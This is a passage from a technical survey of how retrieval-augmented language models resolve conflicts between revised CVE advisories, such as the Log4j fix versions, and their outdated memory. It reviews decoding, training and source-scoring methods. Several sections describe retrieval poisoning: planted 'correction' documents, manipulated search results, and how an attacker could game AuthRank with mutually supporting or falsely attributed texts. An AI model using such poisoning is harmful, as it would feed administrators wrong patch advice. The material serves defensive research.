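A researcher who checked only whether the model no longer answered 2.15.0 would mistakenly count an answer of 2.16.0 as a successful update.

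A model trained long after 2021 probably had all three versions in its training data, but it may still not give the latest one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined facts for which four open models could produce the newer answer when given a suitable cue, and found that they still gave the outdated answer by default 4.1% to 10.3% of the time. The notice might act as such a cue because it mentions a later release.

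Adding today's date and the model's training cutoff to the prompt probably wouldn't help with Log4Shell, since the corrections came years before current models' cutoffs. It could help with a recent case such as CVE-2026-34481. If a model's training data included only Apache's first notice, the dates would show that there had been time for a later one.

A notice that said "install 2.17.1 on Java 8; 2.15.0 is not sufficient" should be safer because it contains a correct number for the model to copy. An operator could add the current fixed version to each chunk before indexing it. Deleting the old number would be a mistake, because people running 2.15.0 need the search to find the warning.

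### The missing experiment

To measure wrong overrides directly, a researcher would need CVE records in which a vendor corrected the fixed version, the affected range or the score. Zhou and colleagues paired CVE texts from before and after revision, but used them as training material. The researcher would first ask each model about the corrected field without retrieved data, in several wordings, and keep the records for which the model consistently gave the value from before the correction.

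That check has to distinguish outdated memories from inventions, which are easy to mistake for memories, as Gemma's story about VMware ESXi shows. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for officeholders and football coaches by comparing each answer with a dated list of everyone who has held the post. It classifies an answer that matches a past holder as stale recall and one that matches nobody on the list as confabulation. For vulnerabilities, the revision history of a CVE record could serve as the list.

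Each model would then answer with one of four versions of the corrected advisory:

- The advisory gives only the new value.
- It gives the new value and withdraws the old one by name.
- It withdraws the old value without giving a new one.
- It gives the new value and also rejects some other wrong value that the model never gave.

Comparing the second version with the fourth would show whether the model's own old answer is harder to displace than any other wrong number, a question Kortukov and colleagues left open. The researcher should repeat the test with a direct question, a question that assumes the old fix is enough, and a request for a build file. The score should depend on the software version the model recommends, not on which versions it mentions.

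About 100 records per version would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as Llama2-7B's (9.4% against 0.6%) between advisories that name the old value and those that don't. Measuring an override rate of 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 records. Finding that many could be the hardest part, because models seem to remember few CVE records. Scores from well-known products may be the best place to start.

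The researcher would also have to verify that the updated value is correct. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a 2026 flaw in the agent framework CrewAI whose official record gives no fixed version. Third-party databases inferred that any release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, which the paper calls inaccurate. The release recorded as fixing another flaw, in LlamaIndex, left the function named in the advisory unchanged from the previous release. A model that kept its old answer instead of accepting either claim might have been right.

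Finally, the test should give the same models an equal number of false advisories, written in the same style, that replace a correct value with a wrong one. Without them, a model that copied every document would get a perfect score.

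## Training a model to prefer revised CVE records

Developers can also try to train a model to accept corrections by giving it the old and new versions of revised records and rewarding it for preferring the new version. Zhou and colleagues built a system on this idea, CRVA-TGRAG, mainly to address conflicts over CVE records. The "TG" stands for "teacher-guided", after a teacher who takes students through the differences between two editions of a textbook. The system answers far more accurately than basic RAG, but nearly all of the measured gain comes from finding the right record.

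### A dataset of old and new values

The premise is that CVE records change often enough to make a model's memory unreliable. Zhou and colleagues count more than 30,000 changed records, which is roughly 15% of the decade's total of over 200,000.

For their dataset, they searched CVE files from 2024 for records published in earlier years and since modified. They found 3,332 and kept the 1,060 with a severity of "HIGH". They then prompted a language model to act as a cybersecurity professor, compare the two versions of each record and summarise the changes. Each entry holds the CVE number, the old value, the new value and the summary. The paper's introduction gives the dataset's size as 1,260 pairs and doesn't explain the difference.

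In CVSS, "high" covers scores from 7.0 to 8.9, and "critical" starts at 9.0. If Zhou and colleagues applied their filter literally, it removed Log4Shell, CVE-2021-45046 and many of the other famous flaws that a model is most likely to remember. A modified record also doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier version, because an editor may only have added a link or reworded a sentence. Zhou and colleagues don't break the changes down by type, so the dataset may contain fewer real conflicts than its size suggests.

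### Finding the record

CRVA-TGRAG works in two stages, retrieval and generation. Zhou and colleagues first saved each CVE record as a separate file. Their program then joined the files and split the combined text into chunks again wherever the meaning changed sharply, which it defined as a distance above the 90th percentile between the embedding vectors of one passage and the next. It attached the CVE number to each larger "parent" chunk so that the search could use it.

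Joining the files seems unnecessary, because every record already had its own file and number. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a small chunk can still contain information about a neighbouring CVE, and keeping one record per chunk would prevent that.

The search relies mainly on the keyword score, so an exact match on the CVE number counts heavily. The system also rewrites each question with synonyms and searches with those variants.

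### Preference training on one record

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-8B, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Here the new value of a record was preferred and the old value rejected. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

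$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

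Suppose the prompt asks for the CVSS score of CVE-2021-45046, the preferred answer is 9.0, and the rejected one is 3.7. Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.693$. Suppose training then doubles the probability of "9.0" and halves that of "3.7". With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the expression in the inner brackets becomes $0.1\times(\ln 2+\ln 2)\approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

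The loss depends only on how much the probability of one answer changes relative to that of the other. If the probability of "9.0" fell to half its original value and that of "3.7" fell to an eighth, the loss would still be 0.626. DPO can therefore make a model less likely to give an outdated score without making it more likely to give the current one.

The formula also has no term for time. The model learns to prefer one text over another, and it could base that preference on any regular difference between the two sets of texts. If revised records tend to be longer or more severe, for example, the model could learn to prefer long or alarming answers.

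The paper leaves two details of the training unclear. In the printed algorithm, people rank two answers sampled from the model, but the main text describes using the old and new values as the pair, which fits the dataset better. The paper also doesn't specify whether $x$ contained a retrieved record. Training could change what the model remembers or how it answers in either case, but it could change how the model treats a document that contradicts its memory only if $x$ contained such a record.

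### Most of the gain came from retrieval

Zhou and colleagues graded the answers from 0 to 1 on measures from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the model's answer that the retrieved text supports. Answer relevance measures whether the model's answer addresses the question, and answer correctness measures how well it agrees with the reference answer.

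| Set-up | Model | Context recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, plain question | Five general models | – | – | 0.25–0.91 | 0.29–0.36 |
| No retrieval, detailed prompt | The same five | – | – | 0.01–0.80 | 0.25–0.35 |
| No retrieval, fine-tuned | Llama3-8B | – | – | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| No retrieval, fine-tuned | Mistral-8B | – | – | 0.92 | 0.24 |
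| Basic RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Improved retrieval, fine-tuned | Llama3-8B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Improved retrieval, fine-tuned | Mistral-8B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Basic RAG hardly ever found the record, with a context recall of 0.01, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse using basic RAG than with no retrieval. A record that never reaches the prompt can't conflict with what the model learned in training, so this baseline reflects failed retrieval and gives almost no information about conflict.

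Better retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's correctness from 0.28 to 0.83 without any preference training. Fine-tuned Llama3-8B with the same retrieval also scored 0.83, and fine-tuned Mistral-8B scored 0.88. The extra 0.05 may come from the training or from the difference between Mistral-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues' table has no results for the two small models with the improved retrieval before fine-tuning, so we can't tell which.

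The introduction also swaps the labels on its main gains. It lists the rise from 0.49 to 0.76 as correctness and the rise from 0.36 to 0.88 as faithfulness, but the table shows the reverse. The rise from 0.36 to 0.88 compares Claude 3.5 Haiku without retrieval to fine-tuned Mistral-8B with retrieval, so retrieval probably accounts for most of that gain too.

Studying conflict requires counting how often a model gave the old value and how often it gave the new one, but none of the measures does this. The models may have scored low without retrieval because they remembered outdated records or because they remembered nothing. The second explanation is more likely, given how little other models recalled about CVE numbers. The questions also asked what had changed in a record, which is harder than giving its current value.

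Another measure, the similarity between an answer and the reference, can be high even when the answer is wrong. Answers written without retrieval scored between 0.77 and 0.80, although few were correct. An answer that described CVE-2021-45046 as a denial-of-service flaw would probably score even higher, because it would share most of its wording with the revised record.

The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's. When a search retrieves the current record, even a model without preference training usually answers correctly, so the training has few errors to correct. This agrees with the experiments in which models nearly always followed a correct passage over their own incorrect knowledge.

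### What the training may have taught

The fine-tuned models showed no sign of having memorised the new values. Without retrieval, they scored 0.24 and 0.26, no better than the untrained general models. The paper does not describe a separate set of test records, so the questions may have covered the same records as the training, in which case the models failed to recall even the values rewarded in training.

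The fine-tuned small models did give more relevant answers, scoring 0.88 and 0.92 on relevance. With the detailed prompt, the larger untrained models Llama-3-70B and Mistral-Medium scored only 0.12 and 0.30, probably because they often declined to answer. Correctness was about the same. This comparison is again between different models, but the pattern suggests that preference training can replace "I don't know" with a confident wrong answer, which would make a security assistant worse.

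The best evidence for a useful effect is the faithfulness score, which was about 0.75 for the fine-tuned models and 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini with the same retrieval. If training caused the difference, the models learned to stay closer to the retrieved text. That helps when the text is a current official record, but it would also lead the model to copy false values when the text is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues report no test with a false update, so its effect depends on what the models learned:

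- If they learned to follow retrieved text, they would follow a false update as readily as a true one.
- If they learned to prefer whatever is presented as a revision, planted documents that claim to correct an older answer would work even better than they already do.
- If they learned only the values in the dataset, they might resist a false update to those records, but they would resist the next genuine one too.

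A model that resisted the next genuine update would be a serious problem, because CVE records are often corrected more than once. A training pair collected after the first Log4Shell correction would have favoured version 2.16.0 over 2.15.0, and a model that had learned this preference well would have been slower to accept 2.17.1. Developers would have to retrain the model after each revision, but Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for the cost of repeatedly fine-tuning on CVE data.

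A record can also return to an earlier state, as when Apache withdrew its claim about `%X`. Training on the first change would penalise text that later became correct again. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), which tests memory systems on facts that revert in this way, cautions that a model can still select the wrong value even when told about recency.

For now, CRVA-TGRAG is protected against false updates because its corpus contains only official records, and an attacker can't plant a blog post in it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding web search, but warn that manipulated search results could bring in irrelevant or outdated content. The models' learned preference for revised records would then matter a great deal.

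A fair test would compare the same 8-billion-parameter model before and after training, using the same retrieval and records left out of the training set. For each record, the model would receive the current version, an outdated copy or a false update, and the researcher would count how often it gave each value. The training set would also need pairs in which the later text is false and the earlier one preferred. Otherwise, the model could get every training pair right by always choosing the later text.

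### When both versions are in the corpus

CRVA-TGRAG seems to have searched only current records, but a corpus gathered from many sites will also hold outdated copies. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with Wikipedia in *HOH*. They compared monthly snapshots from June to November 2024, found sentences whose facts had changed, and turned them into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both versions of every article.

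Ordinary keyword search returned the outdated document among the first five results for 88.4% of questions and the current one for 87.1%. Ouyang and colleagues then lowered the scores of older documents. Outdated versions now appeared for only 49.5% of questions, but current versions also fell, to 70.2%, presumably because newer pages on other subjects moved ahead of the current versions.

They also tested three models on a random sample of 10,000 questions, each with a set mix of current, outdated and irrelevant passages. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prioritize the most recent information. The table shows the share of fully correct answers when the prompt contained the current passage and one irrelevant passage, with and without an outdated passage.

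| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage added, most relevant first | Newest first | Newest last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.2% | 81.1% | 88.4% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 66.9% | 70.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 54.5% | 41.4% | 63.9% |

One outdated passage lowered the models' scores by 12 to 25 points when the most relevant passage came first. Irrelevant passages lowered them far less. The Llama models did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newest last. An operator who sorts CVE records by date should therefore test both orders, and retest after switching models.

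Recognising that a passage was outdated didn't always stop a model from using it. Ouyang and colleagues separately checked whether the models could identify which passages were current. Llama-3.1-70B gave a wrong or misleading answer 35.9% of the time when it correctly identified the outdated passage but not the current one, compared with 4.2% when it judged both correctly.

*HOH* doesn't separate the effect of the outdated passage from the effect of the model's memory. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the facts changed, so its memory often agreed with the outdated passage. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles, while outdated information on the web is more varied. Different copies of a CVE record, though, are normally nearly identical.

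The opposite case, in which the model's memory is correct and the retrieved document is outdated, is just as troublesome. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance was reversed, including 60 about software. It counts only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval. When told to follow the document, four open models gave up 17% to 35% of their correct answers about software. In medicine, the highest rate was 91%. GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document. The documents were genuine, so these errors occurred without an attacker.

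Ahmed and colleagues also found that large models usually switched to the current answer when the prompt stated when a document's advice had stopped applying. They asked about each of 50 outdated documents twice, once with a date on which its advice still applied and once with a later date. The dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when this was written as a sentence and in all 50 when it was written as a small table.

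An operator could do the same for CVE records by marking every old version with the date a newer one replaced it, which is in NVD's change history. The program that maintains the corpus has to add the mark, because an attacker can also write "this advice expired on 14 December".

### Why a bonus for recent documents isn't enough

Another option is to add a bonus for recent documents to the search score. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested this on 4,500 CVE descriptions from NVD, with the score

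$$\alpha\cos(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

The bonus halves every $h$ days, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of similarity. Grofsky ran five searches, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record among the first ten results. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a half-life of 14 days, the newest record made the first ten in three of the five searches, but the share of relevant results fell from 84% to 68%.

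The formula does badly at finding the newest version of one record, which is a different task from finding the newest flaw of some type. For example, a corpus that is up to date in October 2026 might contain two versions of a Log4Shell advisory, published two weeks apart in December 2021. With a 14-day half-life, the later version gets twice the bonus of the earlier one, but both bonuses are below $10^{-37}$. The similarity scores are also nearly equal, so a trivial difference in wording decides which version comes first. A much longer half-life wouldn't help, because versions published two weeks apart would then get almost the same bonus.

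Grouping the versions of a document avoids this difficulty. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a question about a function in Node.js 15.14.0 brings up similar pages for releases 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, which describe the function's status differently. VersionRAG stores the versions in a hierarchy and searches the right branch. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of the questions in a test of versioned documents, against 58% for plain RAG.

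CVE records are easier to group, because all versions of a record share a number and each has a modification date. A system could search only the latest version and keep the others for questions about the record's history. The search could still return a blog post that recommends 2.15.0, because the post isn't a version of a CVE record.

### Contradictory threat reports

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, examined contradictions across a wider range of security sources, including advisories and reports on attackers. They sorted the failures of general models such as GPT-5 and of security-specialised models by cause. Contradictory sources contributed to 35.9% of cases for the general models and 26.4% for the specialised ones. For the general models, 17.5% of cases involved contradictions between old and new evidence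 and 25.4% involved conflicting reports, though a case could have more than one cause. The percentages are approximate because four language models did most of the sorting, and people reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed or changed their labels.

Meng and colleagues then tested remedies. In retrieval, they ranked recent and independently supported sources higher and arranged the evidence by date. Separately, they instructed the models to prefer newer claims unless those claims had clearly weaker evidence. The table shows how often the two kinds of contradiction still caused failures in the general models.

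| Remedy | Old against new evidence | Conflicting reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Instructions only | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Retrieval only | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 2.6% | 4.2% |

As with CRVA-TGRAG, changing what the model received helped more than changing how it was supposed to weigh the evidence. The test used benchmark questions and real threat reports, so it gives little indication of how a model that prefers recent sources would handle forged ones.

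Another of their checks would wrongly flag some correct answers about revised CVE records. The check changes details that shouldn't affect a conclusion, such as the date of a report, and flags the answer as unreliable if the answer changes too. This makes sense for naming the group behind an attack, but the right answer about a fixed version often depends on the date. A model that correctly recommended 2.15.0 on 10 December 2021 and 2.16.0 on 14 December would fail the check.

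Some of the contradictions may also be only apparent. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, some advisories presented the patches as a full remedy, while others warned that attackers' web shells (hidden programs for controlling a server) remained after patching. Both can be accurate, since a patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an intruder already inside. A model trained to reject the older advisory in favor of the newer one would lose half of the advice an administrator needs.

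## Rules for choosing between document and memory

Developers can use preference training to try to settle in advance which text a model will favour. They can instead leave the model unchanged and add a rule that weighs the document against the model's memory each time it answers. The published rules use the model's token probabilities, its internal activity, the individual facts in the documents, or the standing of their sources. Most of the tests used general questions. Only the ProveRAG tests used CVE records, though the AuthRank tests included a few questions about hacking groups and one about an internet domain.

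### Why no fixed degree of trust works

Suppose that a document contradicts the model's memory and that one of the two is right. Let $q$ be the share of such conflicts in which the document is right, $a$ the rate at which the model follows right documents, and $b$ the rate at which it follows wrong ones. The share of conflicts that end in a wrong answer is

$$E=q(1-a)+(1-q)\,b$$

The first term counts wrong overrides and the second counts wrong deference.

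If 98% of the conflicting documents are right ($q=0.98$), a model that always follows them ($a=b=1$) is wrong 2% of the time. A cautious model with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, roughly Claude Opus's rates in *ClashEval*, is wrong 10.4% of the time, almost entirely because it rejects correct documents. On a question that an attacker has targeted, $q$ is close to 0, so the model that always follows documents is wrong nearly 100% of the time and the cautious model about 30%.

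The two models do equally well when $q/(1-q)=(1-b)/(1-a)=7$, that is, when 87.5% of the conflicting documents are right. Above that share, this degree of caution causes more errors than it prevents.

An operator can't solve the problem by measuring $q$ and picking the better model. If attackers target one question in a thousand, the average barely changes, so always following documents still looks best even though it fails on nearly every targeted question. To do better on both targeted and untargeted questions, a rule needs information that helps distinguish right documents from wrong ones.

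### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the oldest of these rules, context-aware decoding. It strengthens whatever effect the document has on the model, without checking for such information. The method was meant to stop models from ignoring a trustworthy document, as LLaMA did when a text listed Argentina's three World Cup wins and the model still answered "Two".

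Before a model writes a token, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the document, and combines the scores:

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid c,x)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $c$ the document, and $x$ the question with the answer so far. The strength $\alpha$ is 0 in ordinary decoding. The formula multiplies each token's probability given the document, $p_{\text{with}}$, by $(p_{\text{with}}/p_{\text{without}})^{\alpha}$, where $p_{\text{without}}$ is the token's probability without the document, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

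In an invented example, a model has to choose between an old and a corrected version number. The corrected one has a probability of 0.10 without the advisory and 0.45 with it, so the model would still pick the old one. At strength 0.5, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.45\,(0.45/0.10)^{0.5}}{0.45\,(0.45/0.10)^{0.5}+0.55\,(0.55/0.90)^{0.5}}\approx 0.69$$

The model now picks the corrected version. A planted version with the same starting probabilities would also rise to 0.69, because the formula does not depend on whether the document is true.

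The test results have the same ambiguity. Shi and colleagues used Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name passages and counted an answer as correct if it gave the substituted name. At strength 1, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, which is an improvement if the document is a genuine correction but in an attack study would mean that the attack success rate had nearly quadrupled.

The method also raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which already did well on such passages, lost accuracy on them, with its largest version falling from 85.5% to 82.5%.

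### Documents that add nothing

Increasing the document's influence can lead the model to a wrong answer even when the document contains no false claim. Suppose a model gives Log4j 2.17.1 a probability of 0.90 from memory, and a page mentioning 2.15.0 in passing lowers this to 0.70, with the rest going to 2.15.0 in both cases. Ordinary decoding still picks 2.17.1. At strength 1, the probability of 2.17.1 falls to about 0.38, and the model picks 2.15.0.

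*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses the term "neutral regression" for cases where an uninformative document causes a model to lose a correct answer. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but named Richard Harris with context-aware decoding and with two later variants of it.

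Their own rule can return to the memory answer exactly. It compares the two sets of token probabilities by their Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$, which is 0 when the sets are identical. It also checks how far the most likely token leads the second most likely one when the model has no document. The model then writes from memory if

$$D\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{first}}-p_{\text{second}}\ge\kappa$$

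where $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are thresholds that the developer sets. If either condition fails, the model uses the document in the ordinary way, provided it has a clear favourite with the document in the prompt. Otherwise it falls back on a form of context-aware decoding.

Tao and Agrawal tested the rule on 900 questions. The model should have relied on its memory for some and on the document for others. The rule had the best average on all three open-weight models. However, they had set its thresholds using one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions of the same kind, so the result for that model is partly due to fitting. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost correct answers when they read misleading passages, but the rule couldn't be used on them because it needs the scores of individual tokens, which OpenAI's service didn't provide.

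The rule guards against irrelevant pages much better than against a persuasive false advisory. Such an advisory changes the model's probabilities a great deal, so $D$ is large and the model uses the document. The rule also wrongly treats a genuine correction as a document that adds nothing if the correction barely changes a confident model's probabilities.

### Predicting the conflict first

*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DCRD, a method that tries to intervene only where document and memory disagree. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. DCRD compares the attention on the document with the attention on the model's own output, across all layers. A small classifier, trained on examples with and without a conflict,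 uses these values to predict whether there is a conflict.

If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model answers in the ordinary way. If it predicts one, the model uses context-aware decoding with an adjustable strength:

$$\alpha_{\text{adj}}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda s}$$

The score $s$ is meant to measure how closely the model is already following the document. With the paper's settings ($\alpha=\lambda=1$) and a score between 0 and 1, the strength stays between 0.5 and 1.

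The printed definition of $s$ also seems to be inverted. It gives the share of attention on the model's own output, so $s$ rises when the model attends less to the document. The classifier could still work, since it learns from examples what a high value means, but the second step would weaken the correction when it is meant to strengthen it.

The table gives the accuracy of four models on unaltered TriviaQA passages and on passages with swapped names, where the substituted name again counts as correct.

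| Model | TriviaQA: ordinary | Context-aware | DCRD | Swapped names: ordinary | Context-aware | DCRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.4% | 58.5% | 83.9% | 36.5% | 47.5% | 54.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 86.1% | 48.9% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 53.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 88.6% | 55.8% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 56.0% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.3% | 23.3% | 77.6% | 45.6% | 48.1% | 58.3% |

On TriviaQA, context-aware decoding lowered the models' scores by 23 to 52 points, and DCRD avoided this loss. DCRD also made the models follow altered passages more often than context-aware decoding did. Following a document more closely is an improvement only if the document is true.

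On ConflictKG, a set of 4,466 passages that Zhou, Li and colleagues built, Llama2-7B scored 66.0% with ordinary decoding and 77.5% with context-aware decoding. The adjustable strength alone raised the score to 78.6%, and adding the classifier raised it to 81.1%. The classifier was right in 84.7% of cases. Training the classifier on the swapped-name passages instead lowered the ConflictKG score to 76.9%, slightly below plain context-aware decoding. A developer would therefore probably need labelled conflicts from CVE records to train a classifier for a security assistant.

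DCRD treats a conflict as a reason to follow the document, although a conflict by itself doesn't show which side is wrong. LEA had a similar limit, since it couldn't distinguish correct records from wrong ones. An operator could instead use DCRD's classifier as an alarm that prompts the assistant to look for more evidence. The alarm would go off often. If 5% of questions involved a conflict and the classifier were equally accurate on questions with and without one, only about 23% of the alarms would be genuine. That may be acceptable when the response is a quick lookup in an official database.

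### Comparing single facts

An advisory contains dozens of statements, and often only one contradicts the model's memory. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang) therefore breaks retrieved texts into separate facts before checking for conflicts. A language model rewrites each passage as triples such as (CVE-2021-45046, fixed in, 2.16.0), and a program joins the triples into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. The program finds the parts of the graph that match the question and follows links from them for up to two steps. The best-matching chains of facts go on to the conflict test.

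This test measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{t,i}\log_2 p_{t,i}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token at position $t$. The program calculates $H$ with and without each chain of facts. If a chain raises the entropy by more than a threshold, the program concludes that it conflicts with the model's memory and gives it to the model as a correction.

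GPT-4o-mini averaged 68.6% with standard RAG and 78.8% with TruthfulRAG across four sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 68.8% to 78.3%, and Mistral-7B's from 62.2% to 81.3%. TruthfulRAG led FaithfulRAG, an earlier system that also compares facts with the model's memory, by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. GPT-4o-mini also improved slightly on passages without contradictions, from 89.9% to 93.2% on one set and from 97.9% to 98.3% on another.

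Most of the gain seems to come from the graph. Without the entropy test, GPT-4o-mini's average was about 77.4%, only 1.4 points below the full system. This fits CRVA-TGRAG's result, where better retrieval helped far more than preference training did.

It is hard to see how the entropy test works with these thresholds. When a model goes from complete certainty about one version to an even split between two, its entropy rises by 1 bit, averaged over the tokens that differ. That would not exceed the threshold of 1 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B. The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B was 3, which corresponds to an even split between eight tokens. Liu and colleagues don't report how many chains passed the test or what the model received when none did.

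The test also favors facts that contradict the model's memory, which matters for security. A false fact that contradicts a confident memory raises the entropy just as a genuine correction does, so the program would pass on either as "corrective". For a CVE the model has never learned, the true record should make the model more certain, so the program would leave the record out if it applied the rule literally.

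Splitting text into fact triples could still be useful for advisories because it isolates the one field that changed. The triples would have to keep conditions such as the Java version, or the two correct fixes for CVE-2021-45046 would seem to contradict each other.

Attackers have begun to target these methods. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reported in *PURPOSE* (August 2026) that planted documents can also mislead systems that check retrieved texts for consistency.

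### Checking answers against official pages

ProveRAG relies on a fixed set of trusted sources. Fayyazi and colleagues first published it in 2024, and its models are old, but it remains one of the few such systems that researchers have tested on CVE records. For each CVE, it opens the NVD page, then the page for the weakness type in MITRE's CWE catalogue, and then the pages that NVD links to. A model summarises each page's information on exploiting and mitigating the flaw, and writes its answer from these summaries.

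The same model then compares the answer with the original text of the pages. It labels the answer accurate, hallucinated or incomplete, gives a reason, and quotes the matching passages from the answer and the source. This is more useful than a score alone because an analyst can read the two quotations side by side.

The test covered 482 critical CVEs published in 2024 up to 25 July. Without retrieval, gpt-4o-mini's answers passed the check for 11% of the CVEs on exploitation and 6% on mitigation. With ProveRAG, the figures were 95% and 80%. They rose to 99% and 97% when Fayyazi and colleagues added the Aqua Vulnerability Database, a company's collection with detailed advice on each CVE. They added it to both the material for writing the answers and the material for checking them, so part of the rise may reflect a closer match between the two.

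Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, it could miss its own mistakes. Fayyazi and colleagues read some of the results by hand and found that the model also sometimes marked largely correct answers as hallucinated or incomplete when the evidence was long. It marked down one answer about a buffer overflow because the answer described the right kind of compiler protection without naming the particular tools.

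An approved answer isn't always useful to an administrator. The CWE catalogue gives advice for types of weakness, not individual flaws. ProveRAG's approved answer on CVE-2024-0244, a flaw in Canon devices, recommended firmware later than version 03.07, but it also recommended programming languages that prevent buffer overflows, advice that a device's owner can't act on.

The CVEs were newer than the model's training data, so the test contained no conflict with remembered records. The simple rule it offers for such conflicts is to follow the official page. This would block most planted blog posts, but it would also approve an answer that recommended 2.15.0 for Log4Shell, because Apache's entry for CVE-2021-44228 still recommends that version.

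### Scoring the source

A list of trusted pages either includes a source or excludes it. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each document a credibility score. The researchers adapted the score from PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. They developed it for reports on attackers and their tools, which are often too new to verify from their content.

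Since such reports rarely cite one another, a language model infers the links. It compares pairs of similar documents and rates how far the later one continues the earlier one. A link always runs from the later document to the earlier one, and its weight $w$ is the rating. The score of document $i$ in a corpus of $n$ documents is

$$A_i=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j\to i}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,A_j$$

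with $\beta=0.85$. The sum runs over all documents $j$ that link to $i$, and each of them divides its own score among the documents it links to. The program then lowers the scores of old documents and adds a bonus for authors whose earlier documents scored well. When a question comes in, the program retrieves twice as many chunks as it needs, keeps the half with the best scores, and tells the model to give priority to sources with high scores.

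Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS-MARCO questions with one to five planted documents each. It improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The data had no authors or dates, so the improvement comes from the inferred links alone.

They then asked five questions about hacking groups, with a corpus of about 300 excerpts and ten planted texts per question. The system answered four correctly. For instance, it attributed Cozy Bear to Russia based on a Wikipedia text that scored 0.92. The planted texts named China, and the best of them scored 0.31. On the fifth question, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the search returned only planted texts. The best of these scored 0.22, and the model declined to answer.

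Five questions are too few to establish an error rate, as the authors point out. The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the scores. An attacker who did could publish several documents that support each other, or put a respected author's name on a false one.

### How AuthRank treats a new correction

AuthRank can rate a genuine correction as untrustworthy because no other document supports it yet. Only later documents can link to it, so it gets the lowest possible score from links on the day it appears.

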